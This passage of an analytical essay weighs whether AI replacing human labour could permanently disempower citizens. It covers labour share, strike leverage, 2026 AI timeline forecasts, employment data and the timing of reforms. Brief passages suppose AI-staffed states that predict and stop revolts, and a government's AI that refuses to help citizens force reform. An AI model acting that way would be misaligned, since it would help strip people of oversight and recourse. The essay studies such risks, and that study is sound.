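It also matters what kind of work people keep. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work increases or its value rises without limit. Possible examples are energy production, logistics, science and policing. Supplementary work is useful, but growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of courts as examples.

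Restrepo assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. People may keep some supplementary work permanently because using computers for it isn't worth the cost. But their wages can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, so labour's share of income still approaches zero as the economy grows. Such an economy could still have many human potters and waiters, so the number of surviving jobs would be a poor measure of whether workers were still needed.

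The same question arises within a single occupation. In May 2026, Amodei suggested that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, people would spend their time on the other 10 per cent. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, applies this to lawyers. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can spend the day on strategy, which improves the service, and lower prices may attract more clients. But if clients don't want much more legal work, firms will need fewer lawyers. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue more formally in *O-Ring Automation* that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. In that case, measures that only count the tasks AI can do will exaggerate how many workers it displaces.

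### Income is not the same as leverage

Workers' political leverage depends on what happens when they refuse to work and how quickly they can be replaced. Labour's share of income, used so far as a proxy for labour's importance, is a poor measure of that leverage.

A wage reflects what the economy would lose if one worker left, whereas a general strike removes every worker, so the two losses can differ greatly. In the worked example, with *s* = 0.5 and machines doing 99 per cent of tasks, labour receives only 9 per cent of income, but output would fall to zero if every worker stopped, because production needs at least a little of every task. The same is true at 99.9 per cent, when labour's share is 0.1 per cent. With *s* = 2 and machines doing half the tasks, a general strike would reduce output by only 6 per cent. When tasks are hard to substitute, the power to stop production can therefore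 outlast high wages and disappear only when machines can do every task. This is the strongest support the model gives for the idea that the argument depends on how much automation is forecast.

A strike of all workers would be hard to organise, and the model leaves out time and stockpiles. Both mattered to Britain's coal miners, who were about 1 per cent of the workforce in 1974. Their dispute that winter helped put much of industry on a three-day week, and the prime minister called an election over it and lost office. When the miners struck again in 1984, the government had stockpiled coal, power stations burned more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike failed after a year. Nobody could have predicted both results from the miners' small share of national income.

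Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. Jones means attacks on banks or laboratories, but a strike by a few indispensable workers does harm in the same way.

A large income can also make a worker's leverage look greater than it is. Gans notes that as full automation becomes credible, a worker may become more valuable to a firm while the firm's alternative to that worker also improves. Such a worker could be very well paid and still be unable to make a credible threat to leave. American union membership has fallen from about a third of workers in the 1950s to about a tenth, but the labour share stayed stable and so did not reflect most of that decline.

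Income from investments or state payments raises the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues call it "relative disempowerment" when people stay wealthy this way while their influence over the economy shrinks. Trammell adds that highly concentrated ownership of capital would concentrate political and military power to a worrying degree, even if capital received only a modest share of national income.

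Some work matters to citizens for reasons unrelated to output. Restrepo may well be right that an economy can grow without human judges, but a human judge can rule against the government. Korinek and Suh consider reserving some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, to keep labour scarce and wages high. The effect on wages depends on how much labour the reserved jobs absorb, while the effect on citizens' leverage depends on which jobs they are. A law reserving every hairdressing and waiting job for people would do far more for labour's share than one reserving a few thousand military commands, but it would do far less to ensure that someone could refuse an order.

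## How soon and how complete is replacement now expected to be?

Reserving a job for people matters only if a machine could otherwise do it. In November 2026, several forecasters moved up by years their estimates of when AI will be able to do most expert work. Nearly all their new dates are for what AI will be able to do, rather than for when employers will stop needing people.

The word "timelines" can refer to forecasts of capability or of replacement. Mowshowitz (2026) lists six meanings in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including when a system with particular abilities arrives, when it affects the physical world and when human decisions stop mattering. A forecaster might be predicting AI that can take over AI research, AI that beats experts at virtually all tasks, or the replacement of human labour. Employers could still need most of their staff for years after a laboratory had built either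 kind of AI.

### The November revision

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and superintelligence soon follows. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the group's new dates for two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, AI so good that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. All six authors think this will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and so could automate all white-collar work. The authors give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

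Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, had staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes what they did. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including scores on an index of model capability. Since October 2025, those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The speed-up due to AI is then

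1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7,

which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November.

The estimate is sensitive to how the data are analysed. Other reasonable methods give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. With 1.4, the formula gives a speed-up due to AI of only about 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

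Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get from this evidence to a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| What they extrapolated | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| The productivity gains that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
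| The extra research speed gained from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out the further speed-up that would come from automating research, so their dates could be too late. The dates could also be too early, because several of the methods depend on about a year of data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's benchmark scores overstate its real progress, those methods will share the error.

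Others read the same report differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting.

### Dates that move both ways

Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, has moved these dates repeatedly:

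| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's central date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| About the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The first two dates come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which explains that the scenario kept to 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year. The automated-coder dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using it. The table understates the delay during 2025, because an automated coder should arrive before an intelligence explosion. It also understates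 the reversal in 2026, because a superhuman researcher should arrive after an automated coder.

Some of this movement was a response to evidence. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

The group also changed its method. It had relied on "time horizons", the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to measure engineers' speed with AI as a multiple of their speed without it, subtract one, and estimate how quickly the result doubles. For instance,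 engineers who work 1.5 times as fast with AI have a gain of 0.5. If that gain doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast after a year. This measure is closer to what the forecasters want to know, but they still have to decide how large a gain would mean that engineers are no longer needed.

Sentinel, a group that pools the judgements of experienced forecasters, moved its forecast for the arrival of superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported that November.

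### An argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has shortened his forecast. In a 2025 interview with the Limitless Podcast, he gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and at least match the best experts in every field by 2030.

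Patel reached the new dates by analogy with mathematics. AI has solved famous open problems there, where a proof is either right or wrong, but there is little sign that it can ask deep new questions or found new fields. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Laboratories mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they rarely need a new theory to find out, so a system that tirelessly tries combinations of existing ideas should help them enormously. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers already had many of its ingredients before 2017, and one of Patel's friends argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier.

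One weakness of the analogy is that a computer can check a formal proof without running an experiment, while a laboratory may have to train a large model to learn whether an idea works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the resulting delay and the ambiguous goals that researchers have to manage as bottlenecks that current evidence doesn't account for.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the next step in the argument. For progress to explode, better AI would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on 27 November, Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This is a personal judgement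 rather than the output of a model, and it has become earlier. His 2025 joint interview with Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. In it, they compared AI to the horsepower of the Industrial Revolution, which changed the economy only together with new farming, transport, law and finance.

Erdil and Kokotajlo both expect AI to be able to do essentially everything eventually, though their dates differ by more than a decade.

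### What surveys add

AI researchers give much later dates in surveys, and their answers depend heavily on which question they are asked. The largest of these surveys, run by AI Impacts, asks about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both milestones could be reached before employers adopt the technology.

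In October 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when AI would be able to do every task and when it would be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the median dates as 2047 for every task (high-level machine intelligence) and 2116 for every occupation (full automation of labour). An occupation consists of tasks, so AI that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. AI Impacts says that the two questions have always produced very different answers. The researchers may think of more obstacles when they imagine a whole job, but these figures are a poor guide to when, or whether, machines will be able to replace everyone.

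Their forecasts of capabilities have also been poor. In a later survey, from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but it did so in less than two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored many such forecasts and found that most had been too slow. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

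Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on employment or national output by now, so people who misjudge capabilities can evidently still be right about the economy.

### What has happened to jobs

The clearest sign of replacement is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, although the title of their study begins "No Widespread Displacement". In October, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* similarly reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

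Canadian data are a reason for caution about attributing falls in hiring to AI. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy could explain that fall, and part of the fall in exposed jobs too.

Many firms still barely use AI. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, although the share is above 60 per cent in computing and publishing. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 69 per cent, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. But executives asked about their own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment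 or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports a November 2026 test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, a task that two of the Claude models performed at the level of a contractor.

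One small organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but they show how much a benchmark can miss. They are also relevant to the forecasts of automated research, because choosing good ideas and recognising what matters are what Lifland and colleagues call research taste.

### Why the jobs figures refute so little

Suppose one forecaster expects superhuman AI in 2028 and another expects it in 2050. Both would have predicted an economy in late 2026 much like the actual one, so the employment figures give little reason to prefer either forecast. The hiring boom of the mid-1960s was better evidence against the Ad Hoc Committee, because the committee had said the change was already under way.

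A real effect can also be too small to notice in national totals. If young people in exposed jobs made up 1 per cent of a country's workers, a 19 per cent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only about 0.2 per cent, even if none of them found other work. The effect can take years to appear, because firms that stop recruiting but dismiss nobody shrink slowly.

In the scenarios of Patel and the AI Futures Project, AI companies automate their own research before AI can do most other jobs. A few thousand researchers are too small a group to affect national employment, so there might be no warning in the labour market before that broader capability arrives.

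However, employment figures can't support or refute a forecast that full replacement is near, whether they show stable employment or the 19 per cent gap. A better test of the AI Futures Project's forecast will come at the end of 2027. If AI companies still prefer good human researchers to AI alone by then, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the group will have been wrong about its most likely year.

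### From capability to replacement

A forecast of capability says even less about how much work people will lose. In an invented economy, 60 per cent of paid work is digital and AI can do 95 per cent of it. Firms adopt AI for 80 per cent of the work it can do, the law allows this in 90 per cent of cases, and customers accept a machine in 90 per cent of those. The share of all work that AI replaces is

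0.60 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 37 per cent.

AI that outperformed experts at nearly every digital task would still leave almost two-thirds of the work to people, and some of that work might keep wages high.

Adoption is slow partly because being able to do tasks isn't the same as being able to do a job. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60 per cent in mid-2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks at a just-sufficient quality 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. If a project needed ten such tasks, failures were independent and nobody corrected the errors, all ten would succeed only 28 to 74 per cent of the time,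 so firms would still want someone to check the work.

Checking AI's work can use up much of the time it saves. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review all the code. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's models cannot automate all white-collar work because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job. This is compatible with Patel's early date for automated research, because AI research may be unusually easy to automate.

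Automation of physical work is further behind. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Rewiring an old house is much harder. Robots also take longer to deploy than software, because a company has to build each one, whereas it can copy software onto a million computers overnight.

Laws and public preferences can keep people in work that machines do well. US rules require airliners to have two pilots, although software does much of the flying. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but audiences still follow human champions. People who see AI as a normal technology expect such obstacles to slow its effects for decades.

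Kokotajlo expects many of AI's present technical limitations to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated AI research. A superhuman AI might also design better robots and cheaper factories. That is possible, but it adds a second forecast to the first. METR measured how fast models were improving at well-specified tasks, and nobody can extrapolate from that to how fast a country could build robots or amend its aviation law.

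Employers can also replace workers before AI is able to do their jobs. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers may mistake plausible AI output for the skill behind it, and stop training the people who have that skill. The argument is conceptual, and Rohde doesn't measure how often this happens. But if it is right, workers could lose jobs and bargaining power to AI that can't fully do their work, and capability forecasts would predict that loss too late.

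### Better evidence for dates than for completeness

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030, all of which stop well short of full replacement. In the scenario it calls extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The scenarios illustrate a range and aren't predictions, but even the extreme one leaves more than half of cognitive work to people in the year by which Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field. They could both be right, because Patel is forecasting AI's capabilities and the scenarios model how much work it actually does.

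Workers' expectations differ even about what AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030. Only 5 per cent of American workers expected this of their own work. Anthropic's staff know more about AI, but their jobs are also unusually easy for it to do, so their answers are a poor guide to nursing or construction.

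Forecasts of how soon replacement will happen are therefore better supported than forecasts of how complete it will be, as long as the timing forecasts concern digital skills. Forecasters can extend measured trends and check the results within a year or two, and when they have been wrong recently, they have mostly been too cautious. The trends make it likely that AI will do a large share of AI research within a few years. They are much weaker evidence for any particular year, since Kokotajlo's central date moved by well over a year in each direction between April 2025 and November 2026.

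There is no comparable record for full replacement. Kokotajlo and Erdil both expect AI to become capable of it, but they infer this from how general AI seems to be. No data yet show machines approaching full replacement in physical work, or in jobs where the law requires a person or customers want one. The best evidence supports a forecast of early but partial replacement, concentrated in office work. The most extreme claims about gradual disempowerment still depend on a forecast of full replacement.

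## What remains if full replacement is decades away?

Suppose AI will eventually do essentially every useful job better and more cheaply than people, but not until about 2060. Seven five-year parliaments could sit before then, so the present one would have some reason to leave the problem to a successor. Whether waiting is safe depends on how long the reforms take, whether a later government could undo the damage, and whether its citizens could still make it try. People might lose the power to force a change while many still had jobs, so the point of no return could come well before 2060.

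### Slow disasters and early choices

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He called some of these disasters "bangs", such as a nuclear war that killed everyone. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation changes gradually but irrevocably until almost nothing that people value is left.

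One of Bostrom's examples is a race to colonise space. Colonisers who used all their resources to send out more colonisers would spread faster than those who kept some back for other purposes. The race might take a very long time, but Bostrom thought near-term choices could decide whether it happened at all, because it might be impossible to stop once it had begun.

Bostrom's other example is slow conquest by aliens, which he was happy to leave to future generations because nobody can do anything about it now. Both disasters are slow and distant, but they differ in whether present decisions make a difference. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's passage on near-term choices as a forerunner of their own argument, but in it he claims only that such choices may matter. Someone still has to explain why replacing workers with AI would be as hard to stop as a space race.

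Kulveit and colleagues argue that regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed because they still depended on their people. Bostrom classed even a decade-long Nazi-style empire as endurable, because humanity could recover from it. If machines staffed, funded and policed a state, it could neglect its citizens without collapsing, and it might predict and stop a revolt before it started.

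This is a good reason to think the loss could be permanent, but it applies only once machines have replaced most soldiers, police and taxpayers. If that takes until 2060, citizens may keep their leverage for decades. The risk of permanent loss is then a reason to finish the reforms before 2060, but it is a reason to start now only if the reforms will take a long time.

Many political reforms have been very slow. The Chartists demanded votes for all British men in 1838, and Parliament granted them in 1918. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) points out that regulating technology is also hard because technology companies know more about their products than regulators do, pay higher salaries and often lobby against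 change. Slower AI progress would give regulators more time, but it would not make them richer or better informed than the companies.

People also need leverage for as long as the reform takes. If they can force a government to start building an institution but can't force it to continue, the government can abandon the work halfway.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that starts early has to act before it knows what will go wrong. David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early on, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

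Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the smog or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the harm, many other things depended on the car and would have had to change with it. Winner made a similar point about lost flexibility in the same year as Collingridge. Collingridge's version is less encouraging to reformers because it includes their early ignorance of the harms, so it supports waiting as well as acting early.

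Gradual disempowerment would make the dilemma worse. Collingridge assumed that late control would be expensive, but here the people who wanted control might no longer have the power to impose it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a related problem, in which early action on poor information can prevent a harm that later, better-informed action can't. For example, a regulator who waited for proof that a popular automated trading tool was dangerous might not act until after it had caused a market crash.

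Collingridge's own solution was to make decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and reverse easily, and to avoid depending on any one technology. A tax office that followed this advice might buy software from several suppliers and keep some inspectors who could still do the work themselves.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that someone who knew nothing about the future couldn't tell how much to spend on it. A long timetable strengthens this objection, because if software can already do the inspectors' routine work, keeping them in reserve for thirty-five years costs about seven times as much as keeping them for five. But Croy also thinks Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance. The effects of the electric car were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of the petrol car were in 1908, because people had learned from the petrol car. Governments likewise know something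 about how states treat people they don't need, even if they can't predict how AI will develop.

### What ten years of delay costs

The formula *T* − *L* − *R* cannot give the last safe starting date because nobody knows *T*, the year after which people can no longer force a change of course. A more realistic question is how likely a reform is to arrive too late.

Suppose the chance of passing the point of no return is the same every year, as long as it hasn't happened yet. A reform takes 15 years, including any research, and works only if it is in force by then. If the median time to the point of no return is *m* years, a reform that begins *d* years from now comes too late with probability

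1 − 2^(−(*d* + 15)/*m*).

| Median time to the point of no return | Chance each year | Too late if begun now | Too late if begun in ten years | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.9% | 88% | 97% | 9 points |
| 14 years | 4.8% | 52% | 71% | 19 points |
| 35 years | 2.0% | 26% | 39% | 13 points |

The middle row fits someone who accepts Ege Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation and thinks people will keep their leverage until then. If that person came to expect the point of no return in 35 years instead, the loss from delay would fall by about a third, from 19 percentage points to 13, so most of the urgency would remain.

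If someone's median forecast moved from five years to 35, delay would become more harmful, because a 15-year reform has little chance of succeeding on the shorter timetable, whenever it starts. Under these assumptions, delay does the most harm when the median is about 14 years. Moving the median below that weakens the case for starting slow institutional reforms now, compared with other things people could do.

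The case for stopgaps, such as rules that require human oversight, is stronger if the point of no return is likely to come very early. For a measure that takes only two years, a ten-year delay lowers the chance of finishing in time by 57 percentage points if the median is five years, 35 if it is 14 and 17 if it is 35. A stopgap can also help slower reforms. Suppose it halved the yearly chance of passing the point of no return from year two onwards. The chance that a 15-year reform begun now would come too late would then fall from 88 to 68 per cent with the five-year median, and from 26 to 15 per cent with the 35-year one.

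However, percentage points can understate the effect of delay. On the five-year median, waiting ten years cuts the chance of finishing in time by three-quarters, from about 12 per cent to 3. Anyone who means to attempt the slow reform on that timetable should begin immediately, though the table suggests that they might do more good with a quicker measure.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance matters more. It implies that 2027 is as dangerous as 2061 will be if people still have their leverage by then, and few who think full replacement is decades away would agree. If they instead expect the point of no return to come between 25 and 45 years from now, with every year equally likely, the median is still 35 years, but a reform begun in ten years would be ready in year 25, just in time. Delaying the reform by ten years would therefore not reduce its chance of being ready in time, but delaying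 it by another ten would reduce that chance by 50 percentage points.

If the range were 10 to 60 years, again with a median of 35, the first ten years of delay would raise the chance of being too late from 10 to 30 per cent. So with the same median, delay can add nothing to that chance or add 20 percentage points, depending on how confident the forecaster is. If full replacement is forecast to be decades away, the remaining urgency comes largely from the chance that the forecast is wrong. Great confidence would be hard to justify here, given how far off AI researchers' recent forecasts about mathematics were.

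The table is also based on the assumption that the reform will take 15 years whenever it starts. If companies and ministries became so dependent on AI during a ten-year delay that the reform then took 25 years, it would finish in year 35. On the 35-year median, it would have a 50 per cent chance of being too late, and the delay would have raised that chance by 24 percentage points instead of 13.

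### When waiting is reasonable

People will know more about AI in ten years, and a better-designed reform may be worth some risk of finishing late. Suppose a reform designed today has a 50 per cent chance of working if it arrives in time. With a constant yearly chance, ten years of delay pays off only if it multiplies that figure by more than

2^(10/*m*).

With a median of 35 years, the chance of working would have to rise from 50 to 61 per cent, which ten years of evidence might well achieve. With a median of 14 years, it would have to reach 82 per cent, and with a median of five years it would have to quadruple, which is impossible from 50 per cent. Waiting for better evidence is therefore much more reasonable if full replacement is forecast to be decades away.

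However, the calculation treats reform as a single attempt. In practice, a legislature can pass a law, see what happens and amend it, and it will learn some of what it needs to know only by trying. Nobody will know in 2036 whether people have lost influence over large companies since 2026 unless someone starts measuring that influence now.

Early rules can also address the wrong problem. In 1865, Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and it did not exempt light vehicles from a walking escort until 1896. The law did nothing about the smog or the leaded petrol that came later. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on governing AI, finds examples of overreach in early attempts to regulate cyberspace. In the mathematical model of AI regulation in *Both eyes open* (2023), deterring more unsafe behaviour often also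 slows companies down when the risks are low.

Mistakes like these do more harm if full replacement is further away. A ban on AI diagnosis, intended to protect doctors' leverage, might lead to patient deaths every year. That harm would last a few years if full replacement were five years away, but it could last decades if replacement were 35 years away. A forecast of distant replacement is therefore a reason to prefer cheap, easily reversed measures over broad prohibitions. For example, a ministry could publish how many decisions it leaves to software.

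### Will people or their AI solve it in time?

Some researchers think society will deal with the problem before it becomes serious. Forethought, a research group that Will MacAskill and others started in 2024, studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. When it launched publicly in 2025, someone asked whether it would work on gradual disempowerment. A member of the team replied that it was within the group's scope and that two colleagues were quite worried, but gave three reasons for thinking other work more valuable:

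- People would probably foresee the bad scenarios and prevent them, especially with help from advanced AI.
- The more likely scenarios seemed "alien" rather than particularly bad.
- The bad outcomes seemed especially hard to steer away from.

Forethought thought AI would most likely do most AI research within two to eight years, but this early forecast did not make it treat gradual disempowerment as urgent. Dropping the forecast would strengthen the first of the three reasons, because people would have more years to notice the problem while employers and governments still needed them. It would not affect the second, because whether an alien future would be bad does not depend on when it arrives. It would weaken the third, because researchers would have longer to find a way of steering.

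Another commenter answered that foreseeing the problem would not be enough, because each company or country has reasons to go along with it whatever the others do. Bostrom's precedent is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which people predicted and which happened anyway. The ozone layer is a counterexample. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy it, and governments agreed in 1987 to limit them. But those gases came from a small number of manufacturers who could develop substitutes, and a country would give up much more by forgoing AI labour than by limiting the gases.

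Kulveit has responded to such objections by comparing them to a shell game, in which the pea is always under another shell. Someone who studies the economy expects the state to protect people, someone who studies the state expects culture to do it, and so on. As with redistribution, this only moves the problem to another institution that depends less and less on people. The comparison is a good answer to someone who keeps switching institutions, but it is less effective against someone who names one, such as an independent court, and explains why it would last.

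It is harder to dismiss the idea, noted by 80,000 Hours, that if people avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced systems will help them deal with this one. Kulveit responds by asking whose AI it would be. The most capable systems will probably belong to large companies or governments, and by the time those systems can redesign institutions, weaker AI will already have changed the organisations that build them. A government's AI might correctly advise that the constitution needed reform and still refuse to help citizens force the government to reform it.

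*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues the opposite about the people at the top. If AI does what its owners want, it is hard to see why the dozens of people who control the leading companies and countries would let themselves lose power, since they would have the best advice available and every reason to follow it. That argument is fairly convincing for those dozens of people, but they could use the advice to protect only themselves.

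Even if AI helps everyone, waiting ten years for that help will delay a reform unless AI then saves at least ten years of work. In the calculation above, AI would have to cut the reform from 15 years to five, whatever the median. AI could probably save years of research and drafting, but it is much less likely to save years of elections, negotiations and lawsuits, in which many people have to change their minds or give something up. A government could therefore sensibly leave some design work for later while starting the political work now. The states took about 100 days to ratify the amendment lowering the American voting age to 18 after Congress proposed it in March 1971, but a congressman had first introduced the idea in 1942.

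## What remains if AI never replaces all human work?

If some essential work always needed people, companies and governments would always depend on some human workers. By 2060, or 2160, machines might write nearly all software and keep nearly all accounts, while people still rewired houses, nursed patients and commanded troops.

In the wage model, people who do the last few human tasks can keep high wages and the power to stop production if tasks are hard to substitute for one another. States and cultures depend on people in other ways, and some of that dependence could end while most people still have jobs.

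### Taxes, soldiers and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues take part of their account of the state from the American sociologist Charles Tilly, whose *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compared European rulers to gangsters running a protection racket. The rulers he described wanted to win wars and had no plan to build national states. To pay for these wars, they set up offices to collect taxes and encouraged merchants who could lend to them. Their subjects resisted, and because rulers needed their subjects' money and service, they often had to concede protection and accept limits on their own power.

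The bargain could extend to voting. In 1792, France abolished the distinction between taxpaying "active" citizens and other men, around the time it began conscripting much larger armies. But there are many exceptions. The Russian tsars conscripted millions of men without giving them a vote, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 although it did not need them as soldiers. Being needed gives people bargaining power, but they may still get very little for it.

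Rentier-state theory applies the same reasoning to governments that don't need their people's money. Hazem Beblawi defined a rentier state as one that receives large payments directly from foreigners, usually for oil, while only a few of its people do the work that earns them. Giacomo Luciani, his co-editor on a 1987 book about the subject, argued that such a government can tax its people lightly or not at all, which makes them less likely to demand a say in how it rules. John Waterbury disagreed, writing that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

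### What oil did to democracy

Ross (2001) tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country from 0 for complete autocracy to 10 for full democracy, and checked whether fuel exports predicted the score five years later, allowing for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, whether it belonged to the group of advanced industrial countries, and the year.

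Each percentage point of national output that came from fuel exports lowered the score by about 0.035. Countries as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait were in the mid-1990s therefore lost about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other crops, which employ many more people and bring governments less money, did not.

The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross calculated what would happen to a country of 20 million people that discovered oil worth $10 billion a year:

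| Income per person before the discovery | Predicted change in the score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

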